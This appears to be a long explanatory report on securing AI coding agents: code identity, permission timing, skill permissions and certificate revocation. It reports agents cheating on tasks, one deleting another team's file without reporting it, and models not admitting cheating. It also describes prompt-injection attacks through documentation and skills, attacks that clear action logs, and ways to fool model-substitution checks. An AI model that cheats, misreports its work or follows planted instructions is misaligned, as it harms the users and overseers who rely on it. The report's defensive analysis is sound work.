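How often agents cheat varies greatly with the model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report doing so.

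GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The models were acting as agents, so any differences in their harnesses or tools could explain part of the range. Still, the range is wide enough to matter to anyone whose agent can switch models. OpenCode, for example, supports several providers, so Alice could replace the model behind her agent without changing the executable.

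Even the lowest rate leaves some risk. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If Alice's agent met 100 of them and had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating each time, the chance that it would cheat at least once would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%.

Asking the agent afterwards isn't a dependable check. In hacking exercises with explicit rules, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus over 475 runs each.

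### Which model answered?

Alice's laptop can check the harness's signature, but it can identify the model only by the name the provider advertises. The provider, a company that relays the requests, or an attacker who controls a router along the way could serve a different model under that name. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method that tries to detect such substitutions from the agent's behaviour.

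LIDAR gives the agent three small coding jobs, each in two versions. The first is to fix a function that mishandles strings of spaces, and in one version the prompt also tells the agent to run the tests before finishing. In one version of the second job, the test program fails once with a temporary error. The third is to change a function that tidies up usernames, and one version includes an outdated test that contradicts the instructions. Alice's laptop would record which files the agent reads, when it edits them, which tests it runs and how it reacts to a failure.

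The six runs produce one fingerprint, a list of 272 numbers. The researchers collected 15 reference fingerprints for each of 24 models, separately for OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent. For a new fingerprint x, LIDAR then gives each model a score:

s(x) = log[(1/n) Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2t)]

The number n counts the model's reference fingerprints, and dᵢ is the distance from x to the i-th of them, after LIDAR has moved each one most of the way towards the model's average. The distance gives less weight to behaviour that often varies between runs of the same model. The constant t, which the researchers set to 4, controls how quickly the score falls with distance. LIDAR chooses the model with the highest score.

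When the true model was one of the 24, LIDAR chose it 91.39% of the time with OpenCode, 96.30% with mini-swe-agent and 98.89% with OpenHands. This accuracy is possible only because models behave in recognisably different ways under the same harness. In one set of OpenCode runs on the job with the spaces, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file before replying, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests.

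A real audit is harder, because the substitute may be a model that nobody has collected references for. Wang and colleagues tested this with 16 registered models and four unfamiliar ones. LIDAR correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of the fingerprints from registered models, depending on the harness, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of the fingerprints from unfamiliar ones. If Alice's provider served the model it had promised, a single audit would still fail to confirm it about a quarter of the time. A stricter setting lowered wrong acceptances to 2.5%, but also lowered correct ones to about 59%.

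A dishonest provider might also recognise the test jobs and send only those to the genuine model, or train a cheaper model to imitate it. The researchers tested neither, but they did test whether a provider could confuse LIDAR by hiding the model's stated identity or reformatting its final answers. This made little difference on six models. They describe the result as behavioural evidence, not attestation. Alice could use it to decide when to question her provider, but a permission that depended on it would often block the right model.

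### A proof that the program ran

Cryptography can give much stronger evidence about the harness. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which an agent proves to an outside party that a particular program produced a particular output.

The agent's identity starts with a commitment to its program P, written C_P, which works like a hash. It also includes a hash of the agent's security configuration, the user's identifier and a readable name. The agent runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that produces a proof along with each output. Anyone can check the proof without running the program again or seeing its private inputs. For public input x, private input w and output y, it establishes two facts:

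P(x, w) = y and commit(P) = C_P

A thief who steals the agent's signing key and runs a different program can't produce a valid proof, because the commitment no longer matches. An ordinary signature on the output would show only that the signer had the key. Each proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can omit or reorder steps. A further check uses the encrypted connection to the model's provider to prove that a reply came from the provider's server.

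The proof doesn't cover the quality of its inputs. If the library's documentation tricked the model into requesting the private key, the proof would still show that the genuine program received the model's reply and carried it out correctly. It would identify the provider's server but not the model that the server ran. It also wouldn't cover programs outside the virtual machine, such as Alice's usual compiler, although their results could enter it as inputs.

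The step that checks the model's reply seems weaker than Lin and colleagues suggest. In TLS, the protocol that secures the connection, the client and server both hold the keys that protect the data, so a dishonest client could construct a properly encrypted reply that the server never sent. Some similar systems involve another party that withholds part of the key until the reply has arrived, but Lin and colleagues describe only the client recording the session. The check on the user's face has a similar weakness, because it proves that two face templates are alike but not that either came from a camera. Somebody who obtained the stored template could submit it as both.

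Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. The steps themselves ran in less than 20 milliseconds, but generating a proof took between 15 and 40 seconds. Checking one took between 14 and 93 milliseconds. Proofs grew by about 250 kilobytes with each turn of the agent's loop. Each turn also needed nearly 40 seconds of proving, so 100 turns would add more than an hour. That delay might be acceptable for the researchers' example, in which an agent buys a laptop from a merchant's agent, but it would make repairing a test very slow. The user would also have to register each new version of the agent.

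### Adding more to the identity

Other proposals add more facts to the program's identity without proving its execution. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity card with separately signed parts for the developer, the code package, the operator who deploys the agent and the context in which it runs. If Alice's employer is the operator and an attacker takes over its systems, the attacker still can't change the agent's stated developer or replace its code without invalidating the card.

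The card also includes an upper limit on the agent's permissions, which later stages can reduce but not raise. Skills and tools get their own signed credentials, so another service can check who distributed a skill before dealing with the agent. The signatures show who vouched for each part, but not whether a skill is harmless. They all remain valid after a planted paragraph, and also after a change of model unless the description of the context records the model. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance measurements to later publications.

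*AgentKernel*, from the same group, adds a trusted layer between the agent and the ordinary kernel. A remote registry enrols the agent and issues its credentials, while the local layer manages its identity. The local layer also tracks the processes the agent starts and checks their system calls against the agent's permissions. This addresses a weakness in controls that inspect only a tool's parameters, because a tool can start another program that does something else.

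The design also labels outside text before the model reads it. A label can record that a paragraph came from a library's documentation, but the model may still follow instructions in that paragraph. The paper notes that an injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. Its stated contributions are a diagnosis, an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems. They don't include performance measurements.

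Steinder and Franke argue that an agent's identity should depend on its goal, skills, tools, model or context, as well as the identity the platform already gives it. They say an agent finds and uses services as it works, so nobody can list the right permissions when installing it.

Alice has to grant permissions to something that lasts, and an identity that included the agent's goal and context might change every few minutes. Somebody would also have to verify each property. Her laptop can hash a skill file, but it can record only the advertised name of the model and whatever Alice or the agent has written about the goal. It would probably work better to keep a stable identity for the agent and check the other properties separately when it makes a request. Wobber and colleagues made a similar choice in Singularity when they left a program's parameters out of its name.

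Steinder and Franke have implemented part of their proposal in rossoctl, an open-source prototype for Kubernetes, which manages programs in data centres. Rossoctl gives agents SPIFFE names, the type that 1Password proposes, and checks their permissions outside the agents' own code. It does not cover personal devices. Steinder and Franke write that SPIFFE names still need agent-specific properties, and that no standard exists for permissions that depend on an agent's current goal.

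### A limit that doesn't depend on prediction

A binary doesn't determine an agent's behaviour, but operating systems have never needed to predict what a principal will do in order to limit what it can do. Alice's account prevents her from deleting her colleague's files, even though she can still delete her client's files by mistake.

Permissions tied to the agent's code can limit what it can do in the same way. If they exclude the private key, and the kernel enforces this for every program the agent starts, no prompt, skill or replacement model can make the agent open the key file. The key would be equally safe whether the model resists prompt injection well or badly. In Gray Swan's latest tests of prompt injection, iAfrica reports, attackers compromised the most resistant model 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and the least resistant 94.3% of the time.

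The attacks in *CARI* give some idea of how much a ceiling would help. A rule that kept the agent out of `.ssh` would stop the attack that adds a login key, however the attacker worded it, but both commercial products already resisted that attack in the original tests. The attack that installs an untrusted package nearly always succeeded, and a coding agent often has to install packages. The attack that clears the record of the agent's actions succeeded every time, and most harnesses need to write to that record. A ceiling could block these last two attacks only by removing a permission the agent normally uses, or by moving that work to another program.

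Because the binary doesn't determine the model, Alice should also set the agent's permission ceiling according to the worst behaviour she considers plausible, not the behaviour of the model she tested. An agent that behaved perfectly with GPT-6.2 Astra might need tighter limits after she switches to a cheaper model, and her laptop won't detect the change unless the harness reports it.

Code identity can also help assign responsibility. If the log records that a particular signed agent acted for Alice, an investigator can separate its actions from hers and identify the company that approved the harness. Lin and colleagues argue that every agent should be bound to a person or organisation that answers for it, because the law doesn't recognise AI as a legal subject.

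The publisher's signature covers only the harness, so it doesn't settle who was at fault when Alice's agent deleted the folder on Friday. The cause could have been a bug in the harness, a poor choice by the model, a badly written skill, text from an outsider or Alice's own request. To find out, her employer would need a record of the model's name, the skills the agent loaded and the text the model received, stored where the agent can't change it.

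## What is gained and lost by fixing permissions at installation?

When Alice installs her agent, she can decide what it may do before it has read any text from outsiders. On a system that grants permissions at installation, one click usually lets her laptop run programs signed by the publisher and gives the agent a list of permissions, such as access to her projects and the internet. The same click also applies both decisions to later versions, so next week's update keeps the same permissions.

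Alice might trust a publisher but refuse its agent access to her second client's code, or approve version 1 but want to review version 2. A system can separate these decisions, and some already do. Windows requires agents that use its new agent features to have a trusted signature, but Alice decides separately whether they can access her folders. Android lets an app keep its permissions after an update from the same signer, whereas OpenShell rejects a changed program until the runtime restarts.

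### Reasons to decide before the agent runs

The main advantage of fixing permissions at installation is that the request doesn't come from the agent. Once the agent is running, a model chooses which permissions to request and may write the explanation that Alice reads. If an instruction planted in a library's documentation misleads the model, it might request access to her private key "to diagnose a login error". The instruction can't add that permission to a list Alice approved at installation.

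An early review can also be more thorough. Alice's employer can test version 1 on a spare machine, compare its permissions with its purpose, and approve it for hundreds of developers at once. A developer answering a permission prompt mid-task has a few seconds and much less information.

A signature gives the agent an accountable publisher and a stable name, so the employer knows which company to contact when something goes wrong and can block the agent under that name. Microsoft's signing requirement has this purpose too. A rule that blocked the agent by its hash would miss any copy with even one changed byte. But accountability depends on how well the certificate authority checked the publisher, and a dishonest publisher may be able to return under another company's name.

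### Did Android users read the list?

Before Android 6 came out in 2015, Android phones used this arrangement on a very large scale. A user installing an app saw all the permissions it requested and had to accept them all or cancel.

Developers were fairly accurate in listing the permissions their apps needed. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that compares the permissions an app requests with those required by the protected functions it calls. The researchers ran it on 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need. More than half of those had only one extra permission. When the researchers checked 40 apps by hand, they confirmed 17 of the tool's 18 warnings.

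Many of the errors came from developers' confusion. Android's documentation gave the permissions for 78 functions, but the researchers' tests found 1,259 that needed one. Some developers requested permissions for work that another app did for them. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's camera app, which already had it. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege, which they took as support for asking for permissions at installation.

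The users were the weaker part of the system. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in interviews, in autumn 2011. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions when they installed an app. In the interviews, 42% didn't know that the installation page listed permissions. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly, though the marking was strict and about half of all answers were at least partly correct.

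Of the ten participants who knew about the permissions but didn't look at them, three volunteered that they used to. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that her concern faded. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many requests begin to accept them without much thought.

However, 20% of the interviewed users could describe in detail a time they cancelled an installation because of its permissions. The researchers suggested that this minority could protect others by writing reviews. The same hope is reasonable for agents, because only a few people in a company have to read the permission list carefully.

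### Differences between phone apps and agents

The encouraging result about developers may not carry over to agents. The researchers could work out which permissions an app needed because the calls were in its code. But a coding agent's code contains a tool that runs any shell command, and the model chooses the commands at run time, so nobody can determine the minimum permissions the agent needs from its binary.

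The publisher of Alice's agent can't write that list in advance either. Today the agent repairs a test, and tomorrow Alice may ask it to move a database or find out why a server is slow. A complete list would include reading and writing files, running programs and using the network, which together cover most of what she can do herself. With a narrower list, the agent would fail at many of the tasks she bought it for.

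Developers could do better or worse than the discouraging survey result suggests. The survey recruited ordinary phone owners through advertisements, and Alice, as a developer, probably understands better what "write to the repository" allows. But some of the people who ignored the permissions had understood them and lost interest. Alice may also have no real choice if her employer expects her to use the agent and she can't install it without accepting the whole list.

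### What an update inherits

Felt and colleagues noted that in 2011 an Android phone wouldn't automatically install an update that requested more permissions than the previous version. This check catches added permissions, but not a new use of an existing one, such as sending the provider more of Alice's code.

The check also gave developers a reason to request too many permissions at the start, because a permission the app already has can't delay a later update. A coding agent's publisher would have an even stronger reason if the agent updated every few days, because each new request could leave thousands of users on an old version. The publisher would do better to request access to files, programs and the network at installation.

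Alice could instead approve every version, but an agent that updates twice a week would need about 100 approvals a year. While an update waits for approval, her laptop keeps running the old version, including any flaws the update fixes. An employer could review only the updates that change the agent's tools, its default settings or the servers it contacts. The publisher would then have to report such changes honestly, or a reviewer would have to find them.

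### Skills that arrive later

Even a careful review at installation doesn't cover skills Alice adds later. She can install a skill just by copying its folder, which may contain scripts as well as instructions, to the right place.

The standard format for skills has a field where the author can list tools, such as the shell. The agent uses the listed tools without asking Alice first, but it can still use the others, so the field doesn't restrict the agent even though it looks like a list of permissions.

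*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. A language model read each skill's files and inferred that half of the skills could run shell commands, 31% could use the network and 13% could read credentials such as passwords. Of the 6,061 skills whose description the software could read, only 770 (about 13%) declared any tools.

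| Declarations compared with the skill's files | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the skill could do | 457 | 59% |
| Listed something the skill didn't seem to need | 304 | 39% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 157 skills made both kinds of error. The permissions most often left undeclared were shell and network access. The format has no way to declare access to credentials, so the comparison leaves credentials out.

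This is the reverse of the Android result, where developers tended to request too many permissions. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested, so an omission broke the app and the developer soon noticed. A skill works just as well with an incomplete list, but each excess entry removes a prompt that Alice would otherwise have seen.

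These figures deserve some caution because a model judged the skills' capabilities, and the researchers' company, Metano Labs, built the scanner. Skills also may not use every capability they have. When the researchers ran nearly every skill once in a sandbox, only about one in twelve used a shell, though a single run covers few of the things a skill might do.

The study also shows why accepting a publisher and accepting a list should be separate decisions. Among the skills with the most dangerous combinations of capabilities, 1,306 showed no sign of malicious intent and 315 did. A check for malice alone would pass all 1,306, including skills that an attacker could misuse by planting an instruction.

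Skills can change after installation too. Nearly half declared dependencies on other software, and 99% of those skills left at least one dependency without a fixed version. If the maintainer of such a dependency publishes a new release, the skill may download it the next time it runs. The skill's own files stay the same, so even a hash of its folder wouldn't reveal the change.

### Making a skill's permissions count

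*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, May 2026) proposes giving skills permissions that work more like a phone's. Each skill would declare the permissions it needs, the user would approve the list, and the agent's runtime would check every tool call against it. For example, a weather skill would have no access to private email, and a skill that summarises documents couldn't send anything over the network without explicit approval.

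Pirch and colleagues found little of this in existing products. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can install skills by itself, and three similar agents. One of these, IronClaw, prioritizes security and runs its tools in sandboxes. It had four permissions, for actions such as reading workspace files and calling other tools, which the researchers considered coarse. They excluded coding agents because these usually run under tighter control, but Alice's agent loads skills in much the same way as the agents they studied.

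*SkillGuard* (2026) describes such a framework, in which a skill's description lists its permissions and the software checks them every time the agent tries to use the skill. A permission can come from the session's default settings, a particular skill or the user.

The runtime would also have to identify which skill is responsible for each action, which is harder than for apps. An app runs as a process, and the kernel can identify which process opened a file. A skill is mostly text that the model reads alongside everything else, and Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the task, the model and the surrounding text. If a weather skill's instructions lead the model to forward a message through the email skill, a permission check might detect only normal use of the email skill.

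A skill can also fetch code that nobody has reviewed. In one of the researchers' tests, a skill downloaded a program and ran it immediately. This worked on OpenClaw and two of the other agents, and the test didn't apply to IronClaw. A declared list could still help, but only if the runtime also enforced it on the downloaded program.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent reviewer, rather than the skill's author, determine the list of permissions from the skill's files, tie it to that version, and sign it. They haven't built such a system, and they accept that the reviewer's analysis could miss something. Windows already has stricter requirements for tool servers than the skill format has for skills. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), the Windows registry of tool servers by default offers agents only servers that are properly packaged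 and signed and that declare the capabilities they need.

A correct permission list can still allow too much for a particular task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that analyses a repository, collects details of the computer's configuration and sends a report to a server. Every step is appropriate if the user asked for all of that, but collecting the configuration and sending the report are excessive if the user only wanted a local summary of recent changes. The paper counts an action as excessive if the request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it.

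By this standard, 6,590 of 68,312 skills (about 10%) took at least one excessive action when tested on tasks based on what each skill does. A permission list fixed at installation can't prevent this, because it has to include the network permission for users who want the report sent, and the skill keeps that permission when nobody asked for a report.

### People who build their own agents

Requiring signatures is a small burden for a large company, which already signs its software. It is a larger burden for a volunteer who maintains an open-source agent, because a certificate that other people's laptops trust may require a fee and proof of identity. It can also hinder a user who changes one line of such an agent and recompiles it, since the original publisher's signature doesn't cover the new file.

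Android's rule is much easier for a hobbyist to meet than Microsoft's, because a self-signed certificate is enough to give an app a stable name without anyone's approval.

Microsoft lets developers and administrators relax the default checks on tool servers. A developer can put the computer in developer mode and choose a policy that lets nonconforming servers run for testing. Administrators can set a more permissive policy for a group of computers, such as developers' machines. These options keep experiments possible, but they weaken the checks on the computers where coding agents are most common, including Alice's.

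She could instead create her own signing key and have only her laptop trust it. Her modified agent would keep the same name each time she compiled it, and the other checks could stay on. But she would have to keep the key where the agent can't use it, because an agent with access to both its own source code and the key could produce an altered version that the laptop accepts as the original.

Some agents change their own code as part of their normal work. Pirch and colleagues describe this as a distinguishing feature of OpenClaw and similar products. Such an agent's signature would become invalid the first time it changed its code. Its publisher could avoid this by signing only a small fixed core, but then the signature would cover less of what the agent does.

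### Asking later

If Alice can't judge a list of permissions at installation, the laptop could instead ask her for each permission when the agent first needs it. Phones moved in this direction, which gave users more context for their decisions. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days each, with an app that recorded their real decisions. The users made about 36,000 decisions and refused 16.7% of the requests.

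At installation, users were poor at predicting what an app would request, and apps never requested most of the permissions they expected. During use, they refused 26.9% of the requests that surprised them and 12.2% of those they expected. This suggests they judged requests by what they were doing at the time, although they had joined a study about permissions and may have paid more attention than usual.

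People were still confused when apps requested permissions during use, though. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, also from 2021, combined the permission settings of 4,636 Android users with 20 interviews and surveys of 1,559 people. It found several common misunderstandings about these permissions and noted that phones gave very little information with each request.

Explanations may help, but they are a particular risk with agents because a language model can write a fluent one for every request, including a request that began with an outsider's instructions. In the study by Cao and colleagues, only 15% of apps ever gave an explanation. Users refused 7.1% of requests that came with one and 15.4% of those without, though the apps that gave explanations may also have been better apps, which could explain part of the difference.

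Another weakness of asking only at first use is that later uses may happen in different circumstances. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded every time an app used a permission. About 75% of these uses came when the person had no visible sign that the app was running. A user might let an app see her location while she looks at a map, and the app could then keep checking it with the screen off. The researchers showed participants examples from their own week, and the participants wanted to block 35% of them. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, a later field study with 131 people, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) wrote that asking at first use is ineffective because circumstances change in this way.

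The problem is probably worse for agents. If Alice allows shell commands when the agent first runs the tests, she also allows a later command that copies her private key. A separate permission for each program would be narrower, but she might approve Git when the agent only wants to show the state of a repository, and that approval would also let it overwrite a shared branch.

### Asking every time

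The laptop could avoid this by prompting the user before each action, but there would be far too many prompts. Wijesekera and colleagues found that apps on the phones they studied obtained sensitive data, such as locations and text messages, about 213 times an hour. Agents can also require frequent decisions. In NVIDIA's OpenShell tests, the AI reviewer had to make about 46 decisions an hour, although those agents were deliberately pushing for more access.

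Suppose that Alice's agent takes 100 actions to repair the test and needs five kinds of permission.

| | At installation | At first use | At each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts during the task | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| What Alice sees | The publisher and a general list | One request, while she knows what the agent is working on | The exact command or file |
| What her approval covers | Every later task, and usually every update | Later uses of the same permission | One action |
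| Can planted text affect the request? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likely mistake | Accepting a list she hasn't read | Approving a harmless use that also permits a harmful one | Approving a harmful action out of habit |

At ten seconds each, the 100 prompts would take her almost 17 minutes, perhaps longer than repairing the test herself. More likely, she would soon approve them without reading. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit this habit, and that users also tend to grant more than a skill needs. A user who tires of the prompts can switch to bypass mode. A skill's tool list is a less drastic way to reduce prompts, but the skill's author decides which ones disappear.

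A system can combine the three times for asking. Alice's employer could rule out the private key and the second client's code at installation, since no ordinary task for this client needs them. The laptop could ask at first use about a new folder or website, and let the answer expire. Cao and colleagues found that users would have preferred a temporary grant in 24% of the cases where they granted a permission. The laptop would then need individual prompts only for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a package or pushing to a shared branch. If Alice saw only two or three of these prompts a day, she would be more likely to notice one that had nothing to do with her request.

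## How can an agent's authority be taken back?

Suppose Alice asks her agent to repair a test, and the agent then asks to push to a shared branch. She can refuse that request, but the agent may already have started other programs, opened files and obtained a token for the code-hosting service. *Revocation* means withdrawing a permission, credential or signing certificate before it would otherwise end. No single action revokes all of the agent's authority, because different systems granted different parts of it.

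| What to withdraw | Who can act | When it takes effect | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher's certificate | The authority that issued it, often at the publisher's request | When a computer learns of the revocation and next checks the program | Usually, processes that are already running |
| One version of the program | The maker of the operating system, or an employer's security software | At the next launch after the computer receives the block | Every other version, including a slightly altered copy |
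| A file permission | The file's owner or an administrator | The next time a program tries to open the file | Files already open, and copies |
| A running process | Alice or an administrator | Almost immediately | Programs it started, unless she stops them too |
| An open file handle | Usually, anyone who can end the process that holds it | When that process ends | Whatever the process has read or written |
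| A credential for an outside service | The service that issued it, or Alice through her account there | Immediately at the issuer, sometimes later elsewhere | Completed actions |

If the agent runs under Alice's account, the third row hardly helps, because she can't remove the agent's access to a file without removing her own.

### The certificate that signed Codex

In spring 2026, OpenAI had to withdraw the certificate that identified its Mac software, including Codex. The problem began on 31 March with a malicious release of Axios, an open-source library that many programs use to make web requests. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) attributes the release to a North Korean hacking group.

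OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated job for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran the compromised Axios release. The job had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser, the Codex app and the Codex command-line tool. OpenAI blamed the job's configuration, which identified a component by a tag that could later point to different code, instead of by the hash of one version, and set no minimum age for new packages.

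OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. It treated the certificate as stolen anyway, because a thief could have used it to sign malware that Macs would accept as OpenAI's.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 10 April and released new versions of its apps, signed with a new certificate. It also worked with Apple to block new *notarisation* under the old one. Notarisation is Apple's malware scan for Mac apps distributed outside the App Store. If an app passes, Apple issues a ticket, which macOS checks for before opening a downloaded app.

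OpenAI set full revocation for 8 May, 38 days after the malicious release ran and 28 days after the disclosure. It waited to give users time to install the new versions through the apps' own updaters, because revoking the certificate could stop genuine apps from opening. In the meantime, an impostor's app would have had a valid signature but no notarisation ticket, so macOS would have blocked it unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it detected misuse. It reviewed everything notarised under the old certificate and found no evidence of misuse.

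The delay seems reasonable given that evidence, but the protection in the meantime was imperfect. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) examined 44,804 malicious Mac programs and found that 93% had no signature. Such programs can still run if an attacker persuades the user to override the warning. Once running, one common family of password-stealing malware copies itself and removes the marker that macOS puts on downloaded files, so the copy can start without the check. Notarisation can also miss malware. One credential-stealing program passed Apple's scan in July 2025, and Apple revoked its certificate about six weeks later.

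### What happened to installed copies

Apple's *Certificates overview* states that when Apple revokes a certificate of this type, users can no longer install apps signed with it. OpenAI warned that macOS would also block launches. macOS went further, according to heise online's *Alleged malware*. It blocked older installed copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas from opening, displayed warnings that the apps contained malware, and moved them to the Trash. Some warnings appeared on their own, for example just after a restart. Versions signed with the new certificate kept working.

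It isn't clear which mechanism caused this. heise online attributes the warnings to the revoked certificate, while AppleInsider attributes them to XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS. Both may have contributed. According to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*, the company can respond to malware by revoking certificates, blocking individual files and updating XProtect, which moves the malware it detects to the Trash. For users with an old copy of Codex, the warning was misleading because the copy was genuine, but it did get people to stop using it.

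A revocation also has to reach the laptop. CryptoHack explains that macOS checks with an Apple server whether a developer's certificate is still valid, but opens the app anyway if the server doesn't respond, so that apps still work offline. Security engineers call this a *soft fail*. Somebody who keeps a Mac offline, or blocks its connection to that server, may therefore be able to keep using a revoked program.

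### A second incident within weeks

OpenAI soon had to replace its certificates again, this time because of an attack on TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for web applications. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 11 May, three days after the date set for the first revocation, according to @IT's *OpenAIがサプライチェーン侵害「Mini Shai-Hulud」の被害を公表* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident two days later.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware reached two employees' devices and stole a small number of credentials from source code repositories. The incident affected signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started introducing stricter package installation settings that would have prevented the download, but the two devices didn't have them yet.

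OpenAI again blocked new notarisation and signed its apps with new certificates. It found no malicious software signed with any of its certificates. It planned to revoke the old Mac certificate on 12 June, 30 days after the disclosure, and only Mac users had to update by a deadline. On iOS, revoking a distribution certificate doesn't affect apps already in the App Store, according to Apple's overview.

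This meant that some users of Codex's command-line tool had to update twice in quick succession. Version 0.119.0 was the first signed with April's replacement certificate, and version 0.130.0 was the last. Anyone who had updated promptly in April had to update again by June.

### Blocking a publisher or a file

As far as OpenAI could tell, its old Mac certificate had signed only genuine software, so the May revocation disabled only genuine versions. This is the usual drawback of revoking a publisher's certificate. In 2020, Apple mistakenly revoked the certificates of Charlie Monroe, a Mac developer. Monroe was asleep when it happened, according to a statement quoted in *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps*. When Apple revokes a developer's certificates, every Mac connected to the internet can no longer run that developer's software, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How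 does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020).

Apple can instead block a single file by its hash, using a *revocation ticket*. Macs check for XProtect updates daily and for new tickets much more often. A ticket can stop an app that the user has opened before, even if Apple never notarised it.

Revoking the tickets for individual versions of a program can be useful after a key theft. Apple keeps a record of the software notarised under each publisher's key, so the publisher can look for versions it didn't make. Twocanoes quotes Apple's advice that the publisher can then ask Apple to revoke the tickets for only those versions. The genuine versions keep working. But an attacker who still has the key can sign a slightly altered copy, which Apple would need to find and block too.

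XProtect offers something in between, because its rules match patterns that related files share, so one rule can catch variants that Apple hasn't seen. But someone has to find a pattern that appears in the malicious builds and not in the genuine agent, which may be difficult if the attacker only added a few lines to the real agent.

If one release of the agent has a dangerous flaw but the publisher's key is safe, Alice's employer could require a later version. This wouldn't help against a stolen key, because the thief can sign a file with any version number.

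Revoking a certificate also doesn't withdraw the permissions that Alice granted. OpenAI tells companies that its Team ID, the identifier that Apple assigns to a publisher, stayed the same when it replaced its Mac certificate. A company that allows OpenAI's apps by Team ID may not have to change anything, but one that checks the certificate's fingerprint has to update its rule. Since the Team ID hasn't changed, the macOS keychain should keep giving the program access to its saved secrets. This is convenient after a key theft, but if Alice has stopped trusting the publisher, she needs to remove the permissions herself.

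OpenShell doesn't check signatures, so it would let the old version keep connecting to its listed destinations.

### Revoking from a chosen date

Windows allows a certificate authority to revoke a certificate from a particular date, which could in theory spare the good versions. This relies on a trusted timestamp, a statement from an independent service about when the publisher signed a file. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, explain the rule. If a publisher signed a file at time t and the authority chooses the revocation date tᵣ, Windows still accepts the file when

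t < tᵣ

In a *hard revocation*, tᵣ is the date the authority issued the certificate, so every file signed with it becomes invalid. In a *soft revocation*, tᵣ is later. For example, if a thief stole the signing key from the publisher of Alice's agent on 1 June, the authority could set tᵣ to that date. Windows would then accept the versions the publisher signed in May and reject everything the thief signed.

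It is hard to know when the theft happened. If the thief had actually copied the key in April and signed malware on 20 May, Windows would keep accepting that malware. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) identified this problem and proposed hard revocation to solve it, but that also disables the good versions.

Kim and colleagues collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and found that certificate authorities had revoked 5,410 of them, 82.8% by soft revocation. They then compared 891 soft revocations with the signing dates of known malware. In 45 cases the authority had set the revocation date too late, by as much as 1,019 days, and the signatures on 250 malicious files remained valid. (The paper's summary table gives higher figures, 62 certificates and 402 files.)

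### How long revocation takes

Kim and colleagues also measured how quickly certificate authorities revoked certificates used to sign malware. A revocation list shows the date from which a revocation applies but not when the authority published it, so the researchers downloaded the lists every day from April to September 2017. They recorded 2,617 new revocations and found malware signed with 254 of the revoked certificates. For each of these, they counted the days from when the malware was first detected to when the revocation was published.

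The median delay was 38 days, though industry rules gave certificate authorities seven days unless the certificate's owner had a good reason for delay. A minority of certificates stayed valid for years, which raised the average delay to 171.4 days. The longest delay was 1,553 days.

These figures include only certificates that an authority eventually revoked. To estimate how many others were in use, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one source finds n₁ certificates that have signed malware, another finds n₂, and p appear in both, the estimated total is

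N = n₁n₂ / p

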